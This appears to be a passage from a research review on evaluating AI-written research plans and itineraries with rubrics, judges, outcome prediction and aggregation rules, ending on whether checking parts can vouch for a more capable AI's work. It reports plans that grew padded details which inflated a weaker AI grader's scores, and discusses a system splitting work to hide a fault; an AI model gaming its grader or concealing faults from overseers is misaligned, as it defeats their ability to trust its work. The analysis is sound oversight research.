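3. It summarizes the paper's own approach as a reference solution.
4. A second model cuts each list to 10 items and keeps the best of the three problems.

The model being trained sees only the problem. A grader sees the plan, the rubric and the reference solution. For each item, it finds the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines that part breaks, for instance because it is vague, overlooks a flaw or costs more than necessary. An item counts as satisfied only if it breaks none of them:

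score = (satisfied items) ÷ (all items)

One of the problems is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of the items repeat requirements from the problem, such as that the method must be fully automatic. The others cover things the problem does not mention. One requires the method to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation, which was presumably the original authors' solution. A plan that stopped when the model's success on a set of test tasks levelled off would serve the same purpose but fail the item as written.

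### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. The plans covered 100 problems, and three experts spent up to 45 minutes on each.

| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful to a graduate student? | 70.0% |
| Which meets the requirements better? | 77.1% |
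| Which investigates the question more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer about what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

Training with rubrics made the plans more complete but also more complicated, which is natural when the score rises with every requirement a plan covers. One of the guidelines was about efficiency, but the grader, a copy of the model from before training, graded it inaccurately. Its efficiency grades kept rising during training, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, which took no part in the training, kept falling. After about 120 training steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly, so the researchers used the version of the model from step 100.

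The experts considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. But a panel of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' verdicts on the plans (a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The score also depends heavily on how much detail a plan includes. In a separate test, the reference solutions satisfied only 24.1% of the items, while a small trained model's plans satisfied 29.7%. The reference solutions came from the same papers as the rubric items, but the model that summarized them had left out many details.

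Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% for better results is the experts' forecast.

### Leaving room for other designs

Two good plans for the same question may use different datasets, measures or comparisons. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this in their rubrics for 200 papers from the machine learning conference ICML. The rubrics consist of yes/no questions about the broad choices that any reasonable plan should address, and many of the questions accept alternatives. One of the papers is about whether "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse, also make its answers worse. One rubric question for that paper is whether the plan defines a measure of how useful the answers are, "such as" accuracy after a successful jailbreak, and GPT-5's plan passed with a measure of its own.

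Other questions in the same rubric are less flexible. GPT-5's plan failed a question about whether it would analyse how quality loss depends on task difficulty. The original authors did this analysis, but a plan could answer the main question without it. Eight experts, each looking at one paper from their own field, rated how well the rubrics covered the essentials, and average ratings for the rubrics' sections ranged from 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5. The experts did not test whether the rubrics rejected good plans that took a different approach.

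Judges can answer such questions fairly consistently. Two people who graded 30 plans agreed on 88.4% of the answers, and the best AI judge, GPT-5, matched the final human answers with an F1 of 0.937. All the AI judges were lenient, wrongly answering "yes" more often than they wrongly answered "no".

In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid criteria that merely repeat the question, because a plan can meet them by paraphrasing, which inflates its score. They write the question from a paper's goal and background, and base the criteria on its method and experiments. Only 3.7% of their criteria could be inferred from the question alone, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets. About a third of their criteria concern experimental design, which earlier rubrics had mostly left to general guidelines. GPT-5.1 scored 36.6 and 34.1 out of 100 on their two tests, compared with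 61.7 on Goel and colleagues' machine learning problems, though the tests also differ in other ways.

Removing the repetition probably makes it harder to allow for other designs. A criterion that a reader can't infer from the question may be something only an expert would think of, or just something the original authors happened to do. A rubric made from one paper can't show which. Comparing several papers that answered the same question in different ways would help, but many questions have only one such paper.

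There is also little evidence that a high rubric score predicts success. In the closest tests, AI agents had already finished analysing biological data, so the judges could see everything the agents had done and had more information than a judge of a plan would. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), four AI judges scored 792 runs with rubrics, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.93. Runs that reached the right answer scored 72.2% on average and the others 45.8%, but the association was modest. *scBench-Long* (2026) reports a smaller gap, 75.9% to 58.7%, and warns against treating rubric scores as measures of scientific correctness.

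### Telling sound proposals from unsound ones

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognize a plan whose experiments could not properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR and selected those whose reviewers largely agreed about how sound the work was. They turned papers with low soundness scores into 458 "unsound" proposals and papers with high scores into 641 "sound" ones, and left out papers with middling scores.

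Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper back into a proposal by extracting its hypothesis, planned experiments, related work and stated risks, keeping close to the original wording. It had to omit all results and any phrases that reveal them, such as "we show" or "outperforms". GPT-5.4 then split each extracted hypothesis and set of experiments into claims and looked for supporting passages in the paper. The researchers kept a proposal if at least 70% of its claims had support.

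Twelve models then judged each proposal as a whole. With ordinary instructions, they approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. When told to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9%, but the share of sound proposals they approved also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%.

The reviewers had seen each paper's results, which the models had not, so some of their reasons might have been invisible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The paper gives only percentages for this subset, but the whole numbers behind them show how well the experts matched the reviewers:

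| Judge | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models, ordinary instructions (average) | 34.7% | 83.5% |
| 12 models, strict instructions (average) | 84.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary instructions | 72.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4, strict instructions | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary instructions | 34.8% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instructions | 81.2% | 41.4% |
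| Experts | 91.8% (191 of 208) | 58.0% (69 of 119) |

The experts did better than GPT-5.4 on both counts, so the proposals must contain useful evidence that the models missed or gave too little weight. The experts also rejected 50 proposals that the reviewers had considered sound, perhaps because good results had reassured the reviewers. Only one expert judged each proposal, and some experts may have recognized well-known papers.

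GPT-5.4 could recognize gross faults. When Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound proposals experiments that did not fit their hypotheses, the model's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was less sensitive to subtler flaws. The latest models in the test are from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. The researchers did not test a rubric with separate items for faults such as unfair comparisons or test data leaking into training. Such items might help because they direct a model to something it can check, whereas telling it to be strict only makes it reject more proposals.

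### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

All these studies compare a judge's opinion of a plan with someone else's. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out the plans. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about them. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. One further project ended early because its idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method.

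Reviewers had already scored the ideas for an earlier study. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed them.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
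| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They were higher than the human ideas' scores at first and lower at the end, but the final difference is not significant when each idea counts once. The difference in overall score is significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

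The early scores also barely predicted which ideas would do well. For overall quality, the correlation between scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and between 0.12 and 0.16 for human ideas, depending on the method. AI ideas with higher early scores for excitement tended to get lower ones afterwards, with a correlation of −0.32 or −0.39, though with only 24 ideas this could be chance. Reviewers' scores are noisy, which weakens any correlation, but a conference or funder that chose among these ideas by their early scores would have done little better than choosing at random.

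### Whether a better rubric could have helped

After the projects were finished, reviewers paid much more attention to whether the method worked and how rigorous the experiments were. Beforehand, they had often assumed success. One wrote that an idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. The researchers who carried out the ideas also found practical problems that the first reviewers could have noticed. A rubric could have covered many of these faults:

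| What came to light | What a rubric could have required | Could a judge have checked it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The idea called for ethical dilemmas from a dataset that did not exist. | Every dataset exists. | Yes, by looking it up |
| Two datasets lacked the information about speakers that the experiments needed. | Every dataset contains the necessary information. | Yes, by opening them |
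| A method chosen for comparison could not run on the planned models, whose inner workings are not accessible. | Every method can run on the chosen models. | Yes |
| Six AI ideas included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. | The plan fits the budget. | Yes, with an estimate of the cost |
| A project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives. | The plan includes the strongest known alternatives. | Yes, by someone who knows the field |
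| One method used a lot of computing power. | The plan estimates the computing it needs. | Roughly |
| A method hardly improved on simply prompting the model to show empathy. | None | No, only an experiment could show this |

The first three faults are unmet preconditions. A judge who already has to look up a paper's references could look up a plan's datasets the same way. The costly studies proposed with human raters may have raised some early scores. One reviewer praised an idea because native speakers would assess the results, and a later reviewer criticized the finished project for lacking such an assessment. But removing the six ideas with this problem did not change the conclusions, and most of the other changes were routine.

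A better rubric would therefore probably have lowered the scores of some AI ideas, but it could not have replaced the experimental results. Si and colleagues note that the final scores often depended heavily on how well the method performed. A rubric drawn from a successful paper has the same limit, because an idea can have all the features of a plan that worked and still fail.

The ideas in this study are now old, and all of them are about prompting. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals by newer models with papers from 2026. In blind review, the AI proposals scored 20 points lower on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation, so reviewers saw a large gap before anyone had carried out the proposals. However, the human work consisted of finished papers, whose authors had probably dropped many ideas that failed. Reviewers also thought that 86% of the AI proposals came from an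 AI, compared with 39% of the papers, and may have marked the proposals down for it.

Scoring AI-generated ideas one at a time also can't show how narrow their range is as a group. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the real papers.

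### Predicting the result

A rubric cannot establish whether an idea will work, so several groups have tested whether models can predict this. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time, such as o3, did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI research ideas would perform better. A system trained for the task was right 63.6% of the time.

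Current models have some ability to do this without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks. Five models then predicted the score after each change from the existing code, its score, the idea and the new code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted correctly whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 usable ideas, and its predictions had an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.49. If the predictions and results follow a bell curve, choosing the idea that the model ranks highest gives, on average,

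gain from the chosen idea ÷ gain from the best idea = √*R*<sup>2</sup> = √0.49 = 0.70

where both gains are relative to the average idea. For the weakest model, Kimi K3, the figure was 36%. All five models underestimated large changes. The 82% may also be too optimistic for real research, because the models had set out to make the score worse with half of the ideas. Most real proposals aim to improve it, and telling which of them will fail is probably harder.

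No judge could predict such scores perfectly, because the results vary by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this variation in *TasteVal* by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. Assuming that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models scored about halfway between these two errors.

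Records of similar experiments improve a model's predictions more than extra reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to rank proposed changes to AI systems by how much they would help. Across five settings, records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average correlation between its rankings and the actual ones from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. Records from other settings helped less, and a simpler statistical method that relied on them sometimes made large errors. It predicted that a variant of the Muon training method would improve a system because similar changes had helped elsewhere, but that system already used Muon, and the change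 made it worse.

Laboratory experiments are harder to predict. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to eight hours to rank experiments in chemistry, biology, materials science and medicine by their results. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed only in one additive by how much product they gave. The agents could search the web and run simulations, but not look up the answers. On the 100 public tasks, the best agent's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the real ones. The researchers had chosen many of these tasks partly for their difficulty. On 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments and not chosen for difficulty, 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than chance.

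The agents agreed much more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Several AI judges who all approve a plan may therefore be making the same mistake, and adding more judges would not reveal it. GPT-6 Astra was also no more accurate at its highest effort setting than at medium, although it took almost five times as long.

A judge who can't predict a result may still know that it is unpredictable. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and models to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and to rate how predictable each result was. Experts were right only about 20% of the time, and models 14% to 26%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they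 gave. The study used models from before 2026, and newer ones may rate predictability more accurately. When evaluating a plan, recognizing which results are unpredictable could matter more than predicting results accurately, because it shows which steps need a small trial before anyone commits to the rest.

Quick trials can also make up for weak predictions. In Jaffe and Sherburn's main experiment, models and human experts chose a series of machine learning experiments, and a separate AI agent ran each one and reported the result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same score, although the estimate is uncertain. The tasks suited this approach because each had a reliable score that took only minutes to calculate. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, became about half as efficient, though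 with so few tasks this could be chance.

When experiments take few resources, an agent can try every idea. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that does this, and its results show that an idea's feasibility depends on which model carries it out. In one test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet successfully carried out 84% of its own ideas, while GPT-5 succeeded with only 42% of the same ideas. In another test, the figures were 90% for Claude and 78% for GPT-5.

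## How verdicts on parts are combined into a verdict on the whole

A judge who checks every step of a plan or every item of a rubric produces a list of verdicts, but readers usually want a single verdict. The rule for combining the list can matter as much as the verdicts in it, because the same list can score 95% under one rule and be rejected outright under another.

### Four rules

Suppose a work has *n* parts and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the verdict on part *i*, where 0 is a failure and 1 is a pass. The table shows the results of four rules for a plan with 20 steps, of which 19 pass and one fails.

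| Rule | Formula | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v<sub>n</sub>*) ÷ *n* | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>*, with weights that add up to 1 | 0.70 if the failed step has a weight of 0.3 |
| Weakest link | The smallest of *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>n</sub>* | 0 |
| Holistic verdict informed by the parts | *J*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>n</sub>*, the whole work), where *J* is a judge's decision | Depends on the judge |

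Averaging the verdicts suits works whose parts are useful separately. A biography with one wrong date in 20 is still mostly right, but a travel plan fails if its only flight does not exist, even if the other 19 parts are correct. The weakest-link rule, which Ought used for arguments, judges the whole by its worst part. It suits plans like this one, but it counts a trivial fault as much as a fatal one.

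A weighted sum can distinguish essential parts from minor ones if the weights are well chosen. With a pass mark of *t*, one failed part makes an otherwise perfect work fail only if that part's weight is more than 1 − *t*. If the pass mark is 0.75, the part's weight must be more than 0.25, however essential the part is.

One remedy is to set a minimum score for each part. Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, score itineraries out of 100 on budget (30% of the total), use of time (25%), route (20%), variety (15%) and compliance with other constraints (10%). Their program accepts an itinerary only if the total is at least 75 and no single score is below 60. A serious violation lowers the compliance score by 50 points, so an itinerary with one such violation and no other faults would total 95 but be rejected because its compliance score is 50.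 A minor violation lowers the compliance score by 20 points, so an itinerary with two of them would still meet the minimum of 60.

A fixed rule can also allow for alternatives. *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of AI agents on geographic tasks, defines a correct itinerary as one that meets two required conditions and at least one of two others. A research rubric could use the same form to accept either of two experimental designs.

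No formula can cover every case, which is the argument for leaving the final decision to a judge who has the list of verdicts on the parts and the whole work. The judge might notice that the parts don't fit together, or that the one failed part doesn't matter. But nobody can recompute the judge's verdict from the list, and another judge may reach a different one.

### Twenty steps that each probably work

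The weakest-link rule has a harsh consequence for long plans. Suppose that a plan has 20 necessary steps, each 95% likely to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

If nobody knows how the steps depend on one another, the chance could be anything from 0% to 95%. For *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, the limits are

max(0, 1 − *n*(1 − *p*)) ≤ chance that the plan succeeds ≤ *p*

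Suppose a plan has 20 steps and events could unfold in 100 equally likely ways. Each step fails in five of them. If all the steps fail in the same five, the plan works in the other 95. If no two steps fail together, the failures cover all 20 × 5 = 100 cases, and the plan never works.

Both extremes are unlikely, but steps often share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the dataset behind every step is unusable, and that the steps are otherwise independent. If each step still has a 95% chance of working overall, the plan's chance of success is 0.97 × (0.95 ÷ 0.97)<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The verdicts on the steps are the same as before, but the plan is almost twice as likely to work.

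A judge can avoid having to assume independence by asking how likely each step is to succeed if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The product of those probabilities is exactly the plan's chance of success:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3 if steps 1 and 2 succeeded) × …

If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being correct given that all the earlier steps are correct, the chance that the whole is correct is 36%, however the steps are related. To estimate these chances, the judge has to consider each step together with everything before it, so splitting loses some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

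Dependence between steps matters much less when the steps are very reliable. For a 20-step plan to have a 95% chance of success, each step would need to succeed 99.74% of the time if the steps were independent. A rate of 99.75% guarantees at least a 95% chance however the steps depend on one another. But that rate allows only one failure in 400, which is a demanding standard for a step in a research plan.

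### Counting constraints and counting plans

Travel planning has become a common way to study these rules, because a program can check most of what makes an itinerary work. Researchers report two pass rates:

micro pass rate = (constraints satisfied in all plans) ÷ (constraints that apply in all plans)

macro pass rate = (plans that satisfy all their constraints) ÷ (all plans)

The micro rate is the share of all constraints that are met, pooled across plans. The macro rate applies the weakest-link rule to each plan, so it is the share of plans that meet every constraint. If one plan meets all ten of its constraints and another meets eight of ten, the micro rate is 90% and the macro rate is 50%.

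Nimasha and colleagues show that the two can move in opposite directions. They used TravelPlanner, a set of travel requests from 2024, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, now a very old model. TravelPlanner has eight commonsense constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant, and requirements that the user sets, such as a budget. Their system wrote itineraries, then revised them to fit the budget.

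| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints satisfied (micro) | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| Plans that satisfy all commonsense constraints (macro) | 35% | 35% |
| Plans that satisfy all the user's requirements (macro) | 50% | 60% |
| Plans that satisfy everything | 25% | 35% |

Judged by the first row, the revision did harm. Judged by the last, it produced more plans that a traveller could use.

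The two results are compatible because the new failures mostly occurred in plans that were already failing. If failures on the eight constraints were independent, a micro rate of 88.9% would give a macro rate of at most 0.889<sup>8</sup>, or 39%, which is close to the actual 35%. The same calculation gives at most 19% after the revision, but the macro rate was still 35%. The percentages are consistent with 100 plans with eight constraints each, in which case there were 89 failures before the revision and 151 after it, spread over 65 plans both times.

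The study's figures are imprecise. It reports that 25% of plans passed fully before revision in this comparison but 20% in another, where a broader revision raised the share to 45%. The figures also don't reflect what later systems can do. Bui, Li and Liu (2026) report in *HiMAP-Travel* that 52.65% of their system's plans passed every check on TravelPlanner's test set, using a model with only 8 billion parameters.

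### Newer travel tests

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, introduced a harder test in January 2026. It includes 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, for which an agent must search databases and write a schedule accurate to the minute. Their composite score mixes two of the rules:

composite = ½ × (commonsense dimensions passed ÷ 8) + ½ × (1 if the plan meets all the user's requirements, otherwise 0)

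A dimension, such as opening hours or cost accuracy, passes only if all its checks pass. The score uses the weakest-link rule within each dimension and an average across dimensions. Nobody would be likely to choose the resulting weights on purpose. One failed dimension lowers the score by 6.25 points, while one broken user requirement lowers it by 50. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) describes an itinerary that scored 93.8% but failed because it scheduled the same attraction twice.

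Zhang and colleagues also report the share of plans with no faults. On Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, updated in March 2026, the leading models rank differently on the two measures. The last column shows the highest possible share of faultless plans if failures were independent.

| Model | Composite score | Faultless plans | Maximum if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0% | 31% |
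| Claude 4.6 Opus | 83.2 | 61.5% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, without reasoning | 81.6 | 26.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.2 has the best composite score, but Claude produces far more faultless plans because its failures are concentrated in a minority of them. Judging by these figures, a faulty plan from GPT-5.2 scores 78 on average, while one from Claude scores only 56. Claude is the better choice for someone who wants to book a trip without checking the plan, but someone who intends to repair each plan by hand might reasonably prefer GPT-5.2.

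The choice of measure also affects which planning methods look best. When Xiao and colleagues compared methods using the model Qwen3.6-27B, Tree of Thoughts had a higher composite score than LATS (82.6 against 80.7) but produced fewer faultless plans (20.4% against 24.2%).

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Opus, 80 at travel tasks and 60 at shopping tasks. The most common problem in both was a failure to combine individual decisions into a plan that worked as a whole, for example when two activities overlapped.

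Such faults are easy to miss if the list contains only the parts. Suppose a traveller has $2,000 for a week and each day of the plan costs $300. A judge could find every day affordable, but the week costs $2,100. The weakest-link rule catches this only if the total budget is an item on the list. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines each constraint together with its scope, the set of decisions it applies to. A rule against repeating restaurants, for instance, covers every meal of the trip. In Bui and colleagues' system, separate agents plan the individual days, and a shared program rejects any choice that would take the trip over budget or repeat a venue.

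### Averages that punish weak spots

A geometric mean is a compromise between averaging and the weakest-link rule. It multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, so one very low score pulls the result down much more than it would pull down an ordinary average. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, use one to combine four pass rates for travel agents. The rates measure how often an agent:

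- satisfies all the traveller's needs;
- names only flights and places that exist;
- produces a schedule that is physically possible;
- refuses an impossible request for the right reason.

Qi and colleagues argue that an ordinary average would let perfect truthfulness make up for an itinerary nobody could follow. The effect of the choice can be calculated from the rates they report for three of their 15 agents:

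| Agent | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Faultless plans for solvable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.5 | 43.8 | 4.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.4 | 47.1 | 10.5% |

The ordinary average ranks DeepSeek-V3.2 above GPT-OSS-120B, although DeepSeek-V3.2 produces fewer than half as many faultless plans. The geometric mean corrects the order, but it still gives GPT-5.6 a score of almost 80, even though more than half of that model's plans for solvable requests have a fault. The geometric mean may be useful for ranking agents, but it is a poor measure of how often a plan will work.

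A weakness of the share of faultless plans is that it depends heavily on which requirements are checked. Most of GPT-5.6's faults concern needs that travellers had not stated. TREK lists suitable facilities for 13 types of traveller, such as people with children, and checks whether each kind of booking in each city offers at least one of them. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks with such needs, compared with a failure rate of 13.3% on its next-worst measure. Leaving unstated needs out of the test could have raised its score considerably.

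Qi and colleagues show that the standard is achievable, because every solvable request comes with a plan that gets a perfect score. But a traveller may still find a plan useful if one booking lacks a suitable facility. The weakest-link rule should apply only to items whose failure would ruin the work.

### When majorities accept the premises and reject the conclusion

So far each part has had one verdict. If several judges assess every part, their opinions must also be combined, and the result can depend on whether this is done before or after combining across parts.

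Suppose that three reviewers agree to accept a paper only if its method is sound and its result is new:

| | Is the method sound? | Is the result new? | Accept the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it holds that the paper meets both conditions and that the journal should reject it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss the same pattern in a court where three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. They call a procedure premise-driven when the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, and conclusion-driven when it votes only on the conclusion. Decomposed evaluation is premise-driven, while a vote among referees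 who each judged the paper as a whole is conclusion-driven.

The conflict can be even sharper with more premises. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each would support this only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different premise, so two of the three accept each premise, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

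List and Pettit prove that majority voting shares this problem with every procedure that accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, gives every judge equal influence and treats every statement in the same way. Every such procedure produces an inconsistent or incomplete set of group judgements for some combinations of opinions.

A group can escape the paradox by giving up one of these conditions. It could vote only on the premises, so that votes on the conclusion no longer count, or it could keep the majority's conclusion and reject one of the premises. A group may also avoid the paradox because of the opinions its members happen to hold. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the paradox disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those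 who reject it. Reviewers who differ only in how strict they are would meet this condition. Reviewers A, B and C do not, because C would have to stand between A and B for the votes on the premises but at one end for the vote on the conclusion.

Neither kind of vote is always more accurate. Suppose that three reviewers each judge a premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another and of the other premise. If both premises are true, voting on the premises accepts the paper 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion accepts it 70% of the time. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly accepts the paper 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises therefore loses fewer good papers but lets through more bad ones, so the better choice depends on which error worries the editor more.

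A third option is to collect votes on both the parts and the whole, and discuss the paper if they conflict. This is impossible in a design like Ought's, where no judge saw the whole argument.

### How peer reviewers weigh criteria

Many conferences already ask reviewers to score a paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, then give an overall recommendation. Reviewers weigh the criteria differently, so two of them can give a paper identical scores and still disagree about whether to accept it. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) discusses this problem, usually called commensuration bias.

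One possible solution is a fixed rule that everyone has to follow. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes how the AI conference AAAI tried this in 2013. The organizers wanted exciting but imperfect papers rather than safe ones, so they told reviewers how to turn scores on eight criteria, each from 1 to 6, into a recommendation. A paper deserved a "strong accept" if it had "a 5 or 6 in some category, no 1 in any category". A paper could therefore qualify with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

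Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. They look for a function *f* that turns criterion scores into an overall score and matches the reviewers' overall recommendations as closely as possible. The only restriction is that raising a criterion score must never lower the overall score. Averages, weighted sums and the weakest-link rule all satisfy this, so *f* could be any of them or something more complicated.

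The researchers then had to decide how to measure closeness. They considered a family of measures, some of which penalize large disagreements more than proportionally, and required the resulting method to have three properties:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the method gives it that score too.
- Efficiency: if one paper's overall scores, in order of size, are all at least as high as another's, it does not end up with a lower result.
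- Strategyproofness: reviewers cannot pull the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting them.

They proved that only one measure in the family has all three properties, which is the simple sum of the differences:

total disagreement = sum over all reviews of |overall score from the reviewer − *f*(criterion scores)|

The proof covers a simplified case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers agree on the criterion scores. In this case, the best *f* gives each paper the median of its overall scores. If three reviewers give a paper 8, 7 and 3, the result is 7. The third reviewer could lower the average by changing the 3 to a 1, but the median would still be 7.

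Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. The papers it selected overlapped by 79.2% with those the conference had accepted, so about a fifth of the selections would have been different. The researchers think the change was arguably for the better, but they had no independent measure of the papers' quality to test this. A rule learned from reviewers also carries over any preference that most of them share, good or bad.

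### Itemised and holistic scores compared

Evidence is mixed on whether itemised scores are more accurate than holistic ones. In Zhang's tests of AI judges, the result depended on whether the judge split the candidate answer or the reference answer. PremiseCheck did no better than a holistic verdict, but averaging the two worked better than the holistic verdict alone on one set of reviews. This supports using the verdicts on the parts to inform a holistic judgement rather than replace it.

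In travel planning, researchers have used both fixed checks and AI judges to measure how well a plan suits a particular traveller. TREK checks plans against its lists of facilities, so anyone who repeats the check gets the same result. Qi and colleagues chose this method partly because AI judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or their own. But a plan could include every listed facility and still bore the traveller.

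Nimasha and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each plan from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the user's profile and request. They told it to ignore budgets and logistics, which other parts of the evaluation covered. On 100 plans, its ratings agreed closely with those of three people (weighted kappa 0.82). But the researchers had designed the plans to vary widely in how personalized they were, which probably made agreement easier.

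They then used the same judge to test their own system. Plans based on the request alone scored 40%, and plans that also used the traveller's profile scored 87%. The direction of the difference is plausible, but GPT-4o had helped write the plans it was rating. If it favours its own style, both scores could be too high, and the overall ratings include no list of items that someone could check for this bias.

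## Whether checking parts can vouch for work by a more capable system

In most of the studies described so far, someone could judge the whole work given enough time, which is how the researchers knew whether the verdicts on its parts were any good. If an AI system is more capable than every available judge, nobody can do that, and trust in the whole has to rest on the parts. The argument for relying on them has four premises:

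1. Someone can split the work into parts that the judge is able to assess.
2. If every part is sound, the whole is sound.
3. The judge rarely makes mistakes about the parts, or someone can find those mistakes.
4. The system that wrote the work cannot choose a split that hides a fault.

If all four hold, a judge can trust work they could not have assessed unaided. Otherwise, the work may be wrong or harmful even if every part passes.

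### Whether the parts are within the judge's ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), denies that people can check the outputs that matter most. In *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), he argues that people can't tell by inspecting a very capable AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a real world that people only partly understand. If they could foresee every effect of a plan, it would have to come from a system weaker than they are in that field. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. That person could presumably confirm that each pipe fits the next, but wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because that depends on laws of physics they don't know.

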